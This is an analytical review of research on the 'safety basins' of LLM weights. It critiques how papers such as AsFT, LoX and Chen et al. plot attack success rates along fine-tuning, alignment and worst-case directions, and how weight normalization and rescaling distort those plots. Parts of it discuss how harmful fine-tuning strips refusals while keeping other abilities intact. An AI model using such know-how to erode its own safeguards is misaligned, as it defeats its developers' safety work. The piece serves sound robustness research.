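Peng and colleagues also wanted to show the path that fine-tuning took. They saved a checkpoint after each round and projected it onto the line from the initial to the final weights. With θ₀ for the initial model, θ_T for the final one and D = θ_T − θ₀, the checkpoint θ_t gets the coordinate

a_t = (θ_t − θ₀)·D / ‖D‖²

The formula gives 0 for θ₀ and 1 for θ_T, so every training run begins at 0 and ends at 1, whatever happens in between. The last dot is outside the basin because the team chose a run that ended in an unsafe model.

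Steady progress from 0 to 1 is also weak evidence that training moved in a consistent direction. If training takes five random steps of equal length s in billions of dimensions, the steps are nearly perpendicular. ‖D‖² is then about 5s², and the inner product of D with the displacement after t steps is about t·s². Dividing the second by the first gives coordinates of about 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. A random walk therefore produces evenly spaced dots that lead straight to the edge of the basin. Real fine-tuning is less random than this, but we can't see that from the dots on the line.

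The height under a dot is a separate issue. It belongs to the mixture (1 − a_t)·θ₀ + a_t·θ_T, while the checkpoint lies some distance off the line:

r_t = √(‖θ_t − θ₀‖² − a_t²·‖D‖²)

In the random walk, the checkpoint after two steps is 1.10s from the line, which is itself 2.24s long. Its ASR could therefore be very different from that of the mixture drawn beneath it. Only the first and last dots are sure to have the right height.

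To plot the training paths of image classifiers, Li and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points spreads out most. They applied it to the differences between each checkpoint and the final weights, then plotted the path along the two leading directions, which captured between 40% and 90% of its variation. Peng and colleagues considered using PCA for LLaMA2-7B-chat but rejected it because a matrix with a row for each checkpoint and seven billion columns is too large for existing PCA libraries.

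PCA on a few checkpoints can run without loading all their weights at once. Six checkpoints, counting the initial model, give five differences from the starting weights, and PCA needs only the 15 inner products among those differences. A program can compute these one weight matrix at a time, adding up the results, then solve a small eigenvalue problem. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* uses PCA plots of this kind to compare the paths of two optimizers through weight space.

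PCA would improve the picture but not make it conclusive. For the random walk, the two leading components capture 81% of the variation with six saved points and about 76% with hundreds, both within the range Li and colleagues found for real training. The percentage is also an average over the whole path. Even when the two components capture 90% of the variation, the typical distance from the plane is √0.1, or about a third, of the typical spread of the path, and at 40% it is more than three quarters.

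Reporting r_t for each checkpoint would be more useful, calculated for the plotted plane and in the same units as the distance ‖θ_t − θ₀‖ from the start. A reader could then see that, say, the third checkpoint moved 2.0 units and lies 1.5 units off the plane. Even when r_t is small, the plotted height can be wrong, because some directions destroy refusals within a very short distance. Measuring the checkpoint's own ASR gives the correct height and requires evaluating only one more model per dot, with 80 answers each, compared with 32,000 answers for the plane.

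### The alignment direction

*AsFT* chooses the difference between an aligned and an unaligned model as its main axis:

d_aligned = θ_aligned − θ_unaligned

To compare this direction with the one that harmful fine-tuning takes, *AsFT* fine-tunes Llama-2-7B on 10 to 500 harmful examples and measures the cosine between each update and d_aligned. The cosines average 0.00063, against 0.0085 for random directions. The text gives these averages as orders of magnitude, 0.0001 and 0.001. *AsFT* takes the gap as proof that harmful updates are closer to perpendicular to the alignment direction than chance would make them, and therefore that this direction encodes safety.

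The random baseline can't be right for a whole model. By the formula for two random directions, an average cosine of 0.001 implies about 640,000 dimensions, and the unrounded 0.0085 implies only about 8,800. Llama-2-7B has seven billion dimensions, for which the formula gives 0.0000095. If the harmful cosines were computed over whole models, they are about 66 times larger than chance, the opposite of what the paper concludes.

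The random cosines also vary suspiciously little, from 0.00848 to 0.00849 across six rows of the table, whereas single random cosines would differ from one another by about three quarters of their average size. They are probably averages over a very large number of short vectors, such as the rows of weight matrices, which have 4,096 or 11,008 entries in this model. If the harmful column uses longer vectors, the two columns are not comparable.

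Even with a correct baseline, the evidence would be weak. The two cosines correspond to angles of 89.96 and 89.51 degrees, and harmless fine-tuning, which the table doesn't include, would probably give angles just as close to 90 degrees. The cosines do show that harmful fine-tuning doesn't simply reverse alignment and move the model back towards its base version, because that would make the cosine strongly negative. The model must lose its refusals in some other way.

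*AsFT* also measures how far one can move in each direction before safety fails:

| | Llama-2 | Qwen-2 | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| along d_aligned | 0.1287 | 0.6594 | 0.3069 |
| along the harmful direction | 0.0099 | 0.0149 | 0.0046 |
| ratio | 13 | 44 | 67 |

These ratios are the basis for the "narrow safety basin". They show clearly that the harmful direction is dangerous, as expected of a direction found by training that rewarded harmful answers, but the table has no row for random directions, so it does not show that d_aligned is unusually safe. The measure also takes the largest tolerated step of either sign. Negative steps along d_aligned lead back to the unaligned model, so a large value may describe only the positive side.

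The method based on this idea adds a penalty during fine-tuning for any movement perpendicular to d_aligned. If d_aligned is one long vector and the updates have cosines like those in the table, only about 0.00004% of an update's squared length lies along d_aligned. The penalty then applies to nearly the whole update and works much like an ordinary penalty on moving away from the starting weights.

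This would also explain why penalizing movement along d_aligned did nothing for safety in the paper's ablation, since there was almost no such movement to penalize. *AsFT* does reduce harm. Its harmful score, averaged over several mixtures of harmful and harmless training data, was 4.1%, compared with 21.5% for plain fine-tuning. Applying the same penalty to the entire update would show whether the geometry contributes to this reduction.

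### LoX and its plane

In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) push a model further along the alignment direction before it is fine-tuned. They first align LLaMA-2-7B themselves on 65,600 preference examples. For each weight matrix, they take the difference between the aligned and base versions, split it into simple components ordered by size (singular value decomposition) and keep the six largest. They then add 1.25 times this part to the aligned model. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, the attack success rate (ASR) was 9% with the extra push and 32% without it. After fine-tuning on Dolly, another such set, it was 7% with the push and 52% without it.

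To explain the result, Perin and colleagues draw a plane with the aligned model at the origin. One axis points from the aligned model to the extrapolated one. The other is the average of the two fine-tuning updates, one starting from each model, made perpendicular to the first axis by a Gram-Schmidt step. Both axis vectors have length 1, unlike those in Peng and colleagues' plane, so the coordinates are distances in weight space. The first axis runs from −10 to 10, and the second from −8 to 12 for Alpaca and from −10 to 30 for GSM8K. Perin and colleagues stopped at these limits because larger values broke the models.

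In this plane the aligned model lies in a narrow valley near the unsafe region, and the extrapolated model lies on flatter ground. The LoX plane reaches broken models within 10 to 30 units, whereas Chen et al. put the size of the basin in random directions at about 251 for Qwen2.5-7B. The comparison is rough because the models differ.

The two starting models lie exactly in the plane, but the fine-tuned ones do not, because the second axis is the average of their updates. If the two updates had equal length L and were perpendicular to each other and to the first axis, each fine-tuned model would lie 0.71L off the plane, the same distance its dot appears to have moved within the plane. If the updates were identical, both fine-tuned models would lie in the plane. As a check, the colour under each dot should match that model's ASR after Alpaca fine-tuning, which was 32% for one and 9% for the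 other.

Perin and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning wears away the safety part of the weights. They measure the share of the total change from the base model that lies in the space of the k largest alignment components. After fine-tuning on GSM8K this share drops sharply. But a share also drops when the total grows. Suppose fine-tuning removes nothing and adds an update in a random direction, x times as long as the alignment change. In a matrix with 4,096 rows, the random update puts k/4,096 of its squared length into the safety space, so a share R becomes

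√((R² + x²·k/4096) / (1 + x²))

With x = 1.5, this comes close to the published values:

| k | Before fine-tuning | After, measured | After, random update with x = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.387 | 0.218 | 0.219 |
| 100 | 0.610 | 0.369 | 0.362 |
| 500 | 0.805 | 0.531 | 0.533 |
| 2,000 | 0.964 | 0.757 | 0.790 |

The published numbers are roughly what we would expect if fine-tuning left the alignment change alone and added something nearly perpendicular to it. The fit need not be exact, because the numbers are averages over all weight matrices. The small cosines in *AsFT* also agree with this reading. If this reading is right, LoX helps by starting the model further from the boundary, rather than by protecting a part of the weights that fine-tuning would otherwise erase.

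Before any fine-tuning, the extra push lowered the model's helpfulness from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale and shortened some of its refusals to a bare "No". Part of the flat region in the plot may consist of models that have become less likely to answer requests of any kind.

### Searching for the worst direction

Chen et al. search for the worst-case direction δ, the one that maximizes the loss at θ + α·δ among directions of a fixed length. For a model with n weights, they set that length to √n, or about 83,700 for seven billion weights, so that its square equals the average squared length of Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The search takes gradient steps and resets δ to this length after each one. Along the direction it finds, safety, mathematics, coding and general knowledge all collapse at once, in a shape that Chen et al. compare to a cliff.

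A single damaging direction proves that the model is not robust in every direction, while no number of random lines could prove that it is. If the search had found no cliff, that would not have proved the model safe either, because the optimizer might have missed one.

The plot does not show how close the cliff is, because all the curves reach their maximum loss at the smallest step drawn and then overlap. The raw scores that Chen et al. publish for random directions use steps of 0.0005 in α. If the worst-case plots use the same grid, the first point after the centre is 0.0005 × 83,700, or about 42 units, away, and the cliff could be anywhere in between. Fine-tuning on Alpaca moved the same model by only 3.14 units, so that entire run would fall between the centre and the first point. A logarithmic grid, with points at distances of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, would locate the cliff and require evaluating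 four more models.

Chen et al. define the search as maximizing the plotted quantity, a 0-1 score for whether each answer is right or wrong. Almost every tiny change to the weights leaves this score unchanged, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide the search. The optimizer must therefore have used a smooth substitute for the plotted score, but the paper doesn't name it.

The choice of substitute objective matters because different objectives lead the search in different directions. Raising the model's error on ordinary text leads towards a model that produces gibberish, while raising the probability of answers that begin with "Sure, here is" leads towards a fluent model that complies with harmful requests. A plot that scores only refusals could show a similar sharp drop in both directions.

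Harmful fine-tuning seems to follow a direction that removes safety but preserves a model's other abilities. Chen et al. describe adversarial fine-tuning as moving along nearly worst-case directions, but in their own plot along the adversarial direction, safety collapses while mathematics, coding and general knowledge stay level. Along the worst-case direction, all four collapse. Safety falls sharply along both directions, but an attacker would have no use for a model that had also lost its other abilities.

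### Planes built from gradients

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* plots the loss along axes that are partly random. Both axes start from the gradient of the loss on a fixed set of examples, restricted to the attention and feed-forward layers. The program multiplies this gradient by one set of random factors to get the first axis and by another set to get the second. It computes the loss on a 20 × 20 grid with coefficients from −0.01 to 0.01, using 32 examples, once for harmful content and once for general instructions.

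Axes made by multiplying the gradient by random factors can't be both perpendicular to each other and strongly aligned with the gradient. If each weight gets its own independent factor s, the cosine between the two axes is about (average of s)² / (average of s²). Factors spread evenly between 0 and 1 give 0.25 / 0.33, or 0.75, an angle of 41 degrees, so the plane shows much the same direction twice. Factors that average zero make the axes perpendicular but cancel the gradient's own direction. Each axis is then a random direction with larger components for weights with large gradients, and a step along it is about as likely to raise the loss as to lower it.

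The paper compares the surfaces before and after fine-tuning with a score called structural difference, defined as (1 − |r|) × 100%, where r is the correlation between the two surfaces' curvatures across the grid points. For LLaMA-3 8B after LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on instead of the weights themselves, the difference is 12.79% for harmful content and 71.98% for general data. In the paper's main example, the corresponding differences are 1.46% and 20.37%. The paper concludes from these results that fine-tuning leaves the safety mechanisms structurally intact.

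The score misses too many differences between loss surfaces to support that conclusion. Adding a constant or a uniform slope to a surface doesn't change its curvature, and multiplying the curvature by ten doesn't change the correlation. Because of the absolute value, even turning the surface upside down gives a difference of 0%. The paper also computes the axes separately for each model, so part of any difference may come from comparing two different planes.

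The paper's safety tests show that the score can miss a large rise in harmful responses. LoRA fine-tuning raised the share of harmful responses from 1.4% to 25.5% in Llama-3.1 8B, a close relative of the model in the plots. A modest overall drop in the loss on harmful text is enough to make a model answer many more harmful requests, even if the shape of that loss stays much the same. The average loss on harmful content fell from 8.54 to 8.09 for Llama-3 8B.

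The similarity may still be useful, since the restoration method that uses it brought the harmful share back down to 3.0%. This result is evidence that refusals are easy to recover after this kind of fine-tuning, which is a weaker claim than saying they survived it.

### How far fine-tuning really moves a model

Chen et al. also draw landscapes along fine-tuning directions. To make these comparable with the random ones, they rescale each update to the length of Gaussian noise:

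δ = √n · (θ_tuned − θ₀) / ‖θ_tuned − θ₀‖

This removes the update's length and keeps only its direction. The paper gives the original lengths in a separate table, next to the basin size of 251. The last two columns below are calculated from those lengths. They show the factor by which the update must be stretched to reach 251 and where the real model lies on the rescaled α axis.

| Change | Distance | Stretch to reach 251 | Real position on the α axis |
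|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvBench fine-tuning | 0.071 | 3,500 × | 0.0000008 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca, low learning rate | 0.25 | 1,000 × | 0.000003 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 | 80 × | 0.00004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to its base model | 25.98 | 9.7 × | 0.0003 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 152.06 | 1.7 × | 0.0018 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B to DeepSeek-Distill | 358.99 | 0.7 × | 0.0043 |
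| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,820.83 | 0.14 × | 0.022 |

On a grid with steps of 0.0005, only the last three models are beyond the first point after the centre. That point is 590 times as far from the centre as the model fine-tuned on AdvBench, whose update is even shorter than the distance of about 0.18 that rounding to half precision can move a model of this size. The curve along the AdvBench direction therefore describes models hundreds or thousands of times as far from the centre as the fine-tuned model, on a straight line that training would not necessarily have followed. Refusals may collapse quickly in this direction, but the plot has no point near the fine-tuned model.

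The rescaling is harmless for the comparison between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-1M, the version that Alibaba's Qwen team trained for very long inputs. The real model lies well inside the plotted range, at about 0.0018, and safety is intact within the basin along that line.

Rescaling also hides how far each training run moved the model. Fine-tuning on the same Alpaca data moved it by 0.25 or 3.14 depending on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, but after rescaling both runs appear as arrows of equal length. An axis in unscaled distance, with the fine-tuned model marked, would keep this information.

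Chen et al. also conclude from the table that common fine-tuning runs stay inside the basin and so preserve the model's abilities. DeepSeek-Distill contradicts the premise, since its distance of 359 is outside the radius of 251. The base model is a bigger problem because its distance is only 26, about a tenth of the radius, yet it is the kind of model that Chen et al. exclude from their benchmarks for being unable to hold a conversation. The radius was measured with random noise, so it doesn't apply to the base model, which lies in an atypical direction.

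Chen et al.'s most careful use of a searched direction compares two matched directions to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained only to write code with hidden security flaws can become harmful on unrelated questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, they computed one direction from the gradient on the insecure code and the other from the gradient on secure answers to the same prompts. The safety basin was much narrower along the insecure direction, while MMLU scores stayed level over a similar width along both. Because the prompts are the same, comparing the two curves isolates the effect of the insecure answers much better than either curve could alone. However, each direction comes from a single gradient, while a full fine-tuning run recomputes its gradient at every step.

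## How the length of a weight change is measured

The horizontal axis of these plots shows how far the weights move along a chosen direction, and papers use different units for that distance. Peng and colleagues measure it as a fraction α of each weight matrix's norm, while Chen and colleagues give the standard deviation σ of the noise they add to every weight. Which of two models has the wider basin can depend on the unit.

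### Four ways to scale a direction

Let g be a list of n independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation 1, one for each weight. θᵢ is the i-th weight matrix, θᵢⱼ is the set of weights in it that feed the j-th neuron, and gᵢ and gᵢⱼ are the matching parts of g. "Typical weight" below means the root-mean-square (RMS) weight, the square root of the average squared weight.

| Rule | Direction | Typical change to one weight |
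|---|---|---|
| no normalization | d = g | σ, the same for every weight |
| one global norm | d = g·‖θ‖/‖g‖ | α × the typical weight of the whole model |
| layer-wise | dᵢ = gᵢ·‖θᵢ‖/‖gᵢ‖ | α × the typical weight of its matrix |
| filter-wise | dᵢⱼ = gᵢⱼ·‖θᵢⱼ‖/‖gᵢⱼ‖ | α × the typical weight feeding its neuron |

Dividing a random direction g by its global norm ‖g‖ changes only the labels on the axis. With seven billion weights, ‖g‖ differs between draws by about one part in 100,000, so dividing by it is effectively dividing by a constant, and every weight still gets the same amount of noise.

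The global, layer-wise and filter-wise rules all move the model the same total distance, α·‖θ‖, but they spread the noise differently. For example, a model might have two matrices of 10,000 weights each. Matrix A has a typical weight of 0.01, but half of its neurons have incoming weights of about 0.002 and the other half about 0.014. Matrix B has a typical weight of 0.05 throughout. The table gives the noise as a percentage of the weights it is added to.

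| Rule | Weak neurons in A | Strong neurons in A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| no normalization, σ = 0.001 | 50% | 7% | 2% |
| one global norm, α = 0.1 | 180% | 26% | 7% |
| layer-wise, α = 0.1 | 50% | 7% | 10% |
| filter-wise, α = 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The global rule adds noise almost twice the size of the weights in A's weak neurons but barely changes B. Li and colleagues normalize because a plot would otherwise partly reflect how large the weights are.

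In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) used filter-wise directions to plot the rewards of game-playing and simulated-robot agents in 27 environments. The size and shape of the peaks roughly matched how hard researchers consider each environment to be. For plots along the gradient, they divided the gradient by its overall norm, because its raw length varies drastically between environments and over training. They point out that any peak looks like a cliff if the gradient scale is large enough and like a plateau if it is small enough.

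Layer-wise and filter-wise rules only suit random directions. Rescaling the parts of a vector by different amounts generally changes where it points, which matters if the direction was chosen but not if it was random. Take two neurons with a single incoming weight each, 1 and 10, and a training run that changed them by 0.5 and 0.1. Filter-wise normalization turns the direction (0.5, 0.1) into (1, 10), which is 73 degrees away. *GradVis* (Chatzimichailidis, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2019), which presents a public plotting toolbox, applies this step to directions taken from a training path as well as to random ones, so the plotted plane generally does not contain the directions the path took.

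### The batch-size experiment

Li and colleagues showed how much the unit matters using VGG-9, a nine-layer image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained the network once with a batch size (the number of images used for each weight update) of 128 and once with a batch size of 8,192, about a sixth of the training set. They then plotted the loss along the straight line between the two sets of trained weights.

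In the first plot, the small-batch network sat in a wide valley and the large-batch network in a sharp one, which fitted a common belief that flat minima do better on new data. Retraining with weight decay, a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero, made the large-batch network look flat and the small-batch one sharp. The small-batch network had the lower test error both times, so sharpness on these plots did not track test error.

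The difference in apparent sharpness came from the size of the weights. Both runs went through the data the same number of times, so the run with 128 images per batch made 64 times as many updates. Without weight decay, the weights grew throughout training and ended up larger in the small-batch network. With weight decay, each update also shrank the weights a little, so the small-batch network ended up with smaller weights. In each case the network with the smaller weights looked sharper, even though VGG-9 uses batch normalization, which rescales each layer's outputs so that the size of the weights doesn't affect the network's answers.

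The team next plotted each network separately along random directions. Without normalization, the plots depended heavily on the range of the axis, and sharpness still didn't match test error when the team narrowed the range from ±1 to ±0.2. Filter-wise normalization removed most of the difference between the plots for the two batch sizes. The large-batch networks were still slightly sharper and had higher test error, with or without weight decay.

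Layer-wise normalization worked better than no normalization but failed in one case, where a network trained with weight decay looked flatter than one trained without it even though it had higher test error.

This is good evidence for normalizing, since an irrelevant training setting reversed the unnormalized picture. The evidence for filter-wise over layer-wise normalization is much weaker: a visual comparison of a few VGG-9 plots, with one failure and no measure of how well sharpness and test error agree. Batch normalization is another reason to use the filter-wise rule, because it rescales each filter's output separately. But transformers use RMSNorm, which divides a whole vector of activations by its overall size, so the relative size of different neurons' weights still matters.

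### What safety plots use

Peng and colleagues normalize to make basins on different plots comparable, citing Li and colleagues. However, they use the layer-wise formula, which Li and colleagues found less accurate. Peng and colleagues call it "layer normalization", which is also the name of an unrelated network component, and they don't define "layer". The word most naturally means a single weight matrix, but it can also mean one of LLaMA2-7B's 32 transformer blocks, each of which has seven matrices. Applying the formula to a whole block would add the same amount of noise per weight to all seven matrices, whatever the size of their weights.

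Chen and colleagues add noise to the weights in absolute units, without normalization. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Aligned but Fragile* when they test how well refusals survive small changes. They also add noise to the activations, the numbers that pass between layers, but they scale that noise to the activations' standard deviation, a relative unit.

### Converting α to σ

For one weight matrix the conversion takes a single multiplication. If its typical weight is w, layer-wise noise at step α has a standard deviation of

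σ = α·w

With w = 0.02, a common standard deviation for the random weights at the start of training, α = 0.1 equals σ = 0.002. Going the other way, here is the step α that matches Chen and colleagues' σ = 0.003 for different typical weights:

| Typical weight in the matrix | α equivalent to σ = 0.003 |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.3 |
| 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.06 |

Noise that is mild for a matrix with large weights could be too large to appear on Peng and colleagues' plots, which stop at α = 0.5, if the same noise were added to a matrix with small weights.

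Layer-wise noise also makes each matrix larger. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to the matrix, so by Pythagoras

‖θᵢ + α·dᵢ‖ ≈ √(1 + α²)·‖θᵢ‖

The norm of the altered matrix is 0.5% larger than the original's at α = 0.1 and 12% larger at α = 0.5. The matrix also rotates by arctan α, which is 6 degrees at α = 0.1 and 27 degrees at α = 0.5. The outer part of a safety plot therefore reflects both a rotation of each matrix and an increase in its size. Dividing the altered matrix by √(1 + α²) would leave only the rotation. With unnormalized noise, the growth varies between matrices. At σ = 0.003, the norm grows by 17% for a matrix with a typical weight of 0.005 and by 0.2% for one with a typical weight of 0.05.

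The basin widths from the two groups of papers can't be compared. Each matrix has its own w, so no single factor converts α to σ for a whole model. Even if we knew every w, the two kinds of noise would still damage different parts of the model. Unnormalized noise causes the largest relative change in the matrices with the smallest weights, so the model may fail there first, while layer-wise noise changes all matrices by the same relative amount. The edge of the basin can therefore come from different failures on the two plots.

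Assuming the same typical weight size throughout a model gives a rough conversion from length to α. If a seven-billion-weight model had a typical weight of 0.02, its norm would be about 1,670, and Chen and colleagues' basin of length 251 would end at α = 0.15, three grid points from the centre of a plot like Peng and colleagues'. With a typical weight of 0.01, it would end at 0.3.

Liu and colleagues' noise levels can't be converted even roughly. They describe the noise as absolute and report levels of σ = 1, 1.5 and 2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Taken literally, σ = 1 is about 50 times the typical weight of a matrix with w = 0.02, which would destroy the model. Yet the model's average accuracy on 11 ordinary tasks fell only from 67.8% to 64.9%. The levels are probably in thousandths. That would be consistent with the paper's training method, which perturbs weights by 0.0001 to 0.003.

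The unit of σ affects how Liu and colleagues' results compare with Peng and colleagues'. The share of answers without a stock refusal rose from 13.3% for the original model to 16.3%, 21.7% and 28.3% at the three levels. If σ = 2 means 0.002 and w is near 0.02, safety declined steadily within the first two grid points of a plot like Peng and colleagues', where they found a flat floor for the same model. The two results may not conflict, because Liu and colleagues used different prompts, taken from HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests.

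### What counts as a filter in a transformer

A filter in an image classifier is a small grid of weights that detects one pattern. For ordinary matrices, Li and colleagues define a filter as the weights that feed into one neuron. In PyTorch, the most common software for neural networks, these weights form a row of the matrix. Transformers consist almost entirely of ordinary matrices, but in several of them a row is not the obvious choice of filter.

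Each feed-forward layer of LLaMA2-7B has 11,008 neurons. Each neuron's incoming weights form one row in each of two matrices, so filter-wise normalization works as intended on those matrices. A third matrix maps the neurons' outputs back to the 4,096 numbers that pass from block to block. In this matrix, each neuron's outgoing weights form a column, and each row holds the weights from all 11,008 neurons to one of the 4,096 numbers. Normalizing by row therefore ignores differences between neurons, which normalizing by column would take into account.

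Attention matrices are also divided into heads, which work in parallel on different relations between tokens. LLaMA2-7B has 32 heads in each block, and each head corresponds to 128 rows of the query matrix. Layer-wise normalization makes the typical change in a weight the same for every head, so if one head's typical weight is a third of the matrix's, a step of α = 0.1 changes that head by 30%. Besides normalizing by row or by whole matrix, one could normalize each head separately.

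Each row of the embedding matrix is the vector for one token of the vocabulary. Layer-wise noise is equally large for every token, so it changes short vectors proportionally more than long ones. Filter-wise noise changes each token in proportion to the length of its vector. The output matrix, which turns the model's final state into a score for each token, has the same layout. Refusals depend on this matrix because they usually begin with one of a few tokens.

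RMSNorm multiplies each activation by a learned number called a gain. LLaMA2-7B has 65 sets of 4,096 gains, only 0.004% of its weights, but each gain affects every token the model processes. Their treatment differs sharply between the rules:

- Unnormalized noise hardly touches them. Training starts the gains at 1, and noise of σ = 0.003 would change a gain of that size by 0.3%.
- Layer-wise noise at α = 0.5 changes them by about half their typical size.
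- If each gain counts as its own filter, its random direction can only be plus or minus the gain itself. At α = 0.5 every gain is then either halved or raised by half.

Li and colleagues avoid the corresponding problem in image classifiers by leaving all batch-normalization parameters unchanged. GradVis sets them to zero, presumably in the direction vector, since zeroing them in the network would change the model at the centre of the plot. A safety plot could also leave the gains unchanged.

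Some models also tie their weights, using the same matrix for the embedding and the output. A random change to that matrix then affects both how the model processes input tokens and how it chooses output tokens. The tied matrix can appear under two names in a list of the model's weights, so a program that adds noise to each entry in place would alter it twice, making its noise 1.4 times as large as intended.

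Papers on safety landscapes rarely say how they treat embeddings, gains and tied weights. Peng and colleagues mention none of the three, so a reader would have to check their public code. Liu and colleagues add noise to all parameters, including the gains, and Chen and colleagues add it to every weight. The gradient-based planes in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* leave out the embeddings.

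### Whether larger models have wider basins

The two papers that report wider basins in larger models use different units for width. Peng and colleagues used α to compare the 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA2-chat, and Chen and colleagues used σ to compare Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights.

The LLaMA2 result already accounts for differences in weight size, because α is relative to each matrix. But it is one comparison between two models, and the grid spacing of 0.05 and the variation between random directions limit what it can show.

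There is a plausible reason for such a trend. A trained matrix amplifies some inputs much more than others. Consider a square matrix of width m with r equally strong directions and no response to anything else. It multiplies the length of an input along a strong direction by w·m/√r, while layer-wise noise multiplies it by about α·w·√m. The noise in the output, as a fraction of the signal, is therefore

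α·√(r/m)

If r stays the same as models get wider, the noise matters less. LLaMA2-7B has a width of 4,096 and LLaMA2-13B has a width of 5,120, so the larger model would tolerate 12% more noise. An edge at α = 0.30 would move to about 0.34, which is a shift of less than one grid step. A clearly visible difference between the two models would need another cause as well.

The trend in the Qwen2.5 result also depends on how the typical weight w changes with model size, because σ = α·w makes the noise fraction (σ/w)·√(r/m). Developers commonly initialize weights with a standard deviation that is either fixed or proportional to 1/√m. The Qwen2.5 models range in width from 896 to 5,120. Assuming r is constant, the largest model would tolerate 2.4 times as much noise as the smallest if w were also constant. If w instead shrank as 1/√m, the smaller weights would cancel the effect of greater model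 width, and the basin would have the same width in σ at every size.

Training changes the weights a great deal, so these starting values don't establish the typical size of a trained weight. The norms of the trained models would, but neither Peng and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues publish them. Chen and colleagues put Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 1,821 units apart. The distance between two models can't exceed the sum of their norms, so at least one of the two must have a norm of 910 or more. With seven billion weights, that model has a typical weight of at least 0.011, and noise of σ = 0.003 is at most 28% of that typical weight. This bound covers only one model size, so it doesn't show the trend across sizes.

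Reporting the size of a basin as a distance would exaggerate the trend with model size, because noise of a given σ has length σ·√n, where n is the number of weights. The 32-billion model has 64 times as many weights as the 0.5-billion one, so its basin would be eight times as wide even if both models collapsed at the same σ.

Embeddings also make up a larger share of the weights in the smallest Qwen2.5 model than in the largest, because the vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens at every size. The 0.5-billion-parameter model uses one matrix for both embedding and output, and it makes up roughly 28% of the weights. The 32-billion-parameter model has separate embedding and output matrices, which together make up about 5%. If noise in the embeddings is especially harmful, small models would have narrower basins for that reason alone. Plotting each model again with its embeddings left unchanged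 would test this.

The same uncertainty affects Gan and Isola's finding that randomly altered copies beat the original more often in larger models, since they also used one σ for all sizes. Chen and colleagues' trend is probably real, because it spans a 64-fold range of sizes and the LLaMA2 comparison in relative units points the same way. It would be easy to find out how much of the trend reflects robustness and how much reflects the size of the weights. The Qwen2.5 weights are public, and computing the norm of every matrix takes one pass through the files, without running the models. Dividing σ by the typical weight size, calculated from these norms, would put all the models on a common relative scale.

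## Why the same model can look flat or sharp

Normalizing a direction makes a plot depend less on the size of the weights, but it can't remove the dependence completely, because many different sets of weights compute the same function. Two such sets give the same answer to every prompt, so they are equally safe, but a safety landscape plot can still show a wide basin around one and a narrow basin around the other.

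### Rescaling a ReLU network

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) challenges the belief that flat minima do better on new data, using pairs of networks that have different weights but give the same outputs. The networks use ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying ReLU's input by any positive factor c multiplies its output by c. Multiplying the weights leading into a layer by c and dividing the weights leading out of it by c therefore leaves the network's output unchanged.

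In the two-weight model of Goodfellow and colleagues, the loss is (1 − w₁w₂)², which is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1. On that curve, the curvature is 2w₂² along the first weight and 2w₁² along the second. Both are 2 at (1, 1), but they are 0.02 and 200 at (10, 0.1). The average curvature along random lines is half their sum, so it rises from 2 to about 100. A plot along a random line will therefore usually look sharper at the second point, although both models give the same output for every input.

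In a larger network, curvature falls by a factor of c² within the first layer and rises by the same factor within the second. Dinh and colleagues prove that at any minimum with a nonzero Hessian, choosing a suitable c can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and trace arbitrarily large. In a deeper network, rescaling can sharpen many directions at once.

Two other definitions of flatness also fail. One takes the worst loss within a fixed distance ε of the weights. Shrinking the first layer until its norm is ε brings the all-zero layer within that distance, and a network with an all-zero first layer gives the same output for every input. The other takes the volume of the connected region where the loss stays about the same. For these networks that volume is infinite at every minimum, so all minima are equally flat by this definition.

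Dinh and colleagues could not construct a counterexample for a variant of the sharpness measure that uses the worst point within a random subspace. Random-direction plots resemble this variant, but unnormalized ones can still mislead because they reflect the trace of the Hessian, which rescaling can inflate.

Their construction doesn't carry over directly to current language models, which mostly use smoother functions than ReLU. GELU multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is less than z. GELU(1) is 0.84 but GELU(2)/2 is 0.98, so doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones raises the output by 16% when z = 1. The LLaMA models use SwiGLU, which involves the function Swish(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The same rescaling changes the output of Swish too, since Swish(1) is 0.73 and Swish(2)/2 is 0.88.

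### Exact rescalings in transformers

SwiGLU has a second path that Swish doesn't touch. The feed-forward layer computes

W_down · [Swish(W_gate·x) ⊙ (W_up·x)]

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If the gate matrix stays fixed, the output is linear in W_up, so any factor applied to W_up can be undone in W_down. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, lists this pair together with two in the attention layers. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares queries with keys to decide how much of each value to pass on, and the output matrix maps the result back to the model's main vector. The exact rescalings are:

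- **Query and key.** The comparison uses only products of queries and keys, so one can multiply a head's query weights by c and divide its key weights by c.
- **Value and output.** One can multiply a head's value weights by c and divide the part of the output matrix that reads this head by c.
- **Up and down.** One can multiply the row of W_up that feeds a neuron by c and divide that neuron's column of W_down by c, leaving the gate alone.

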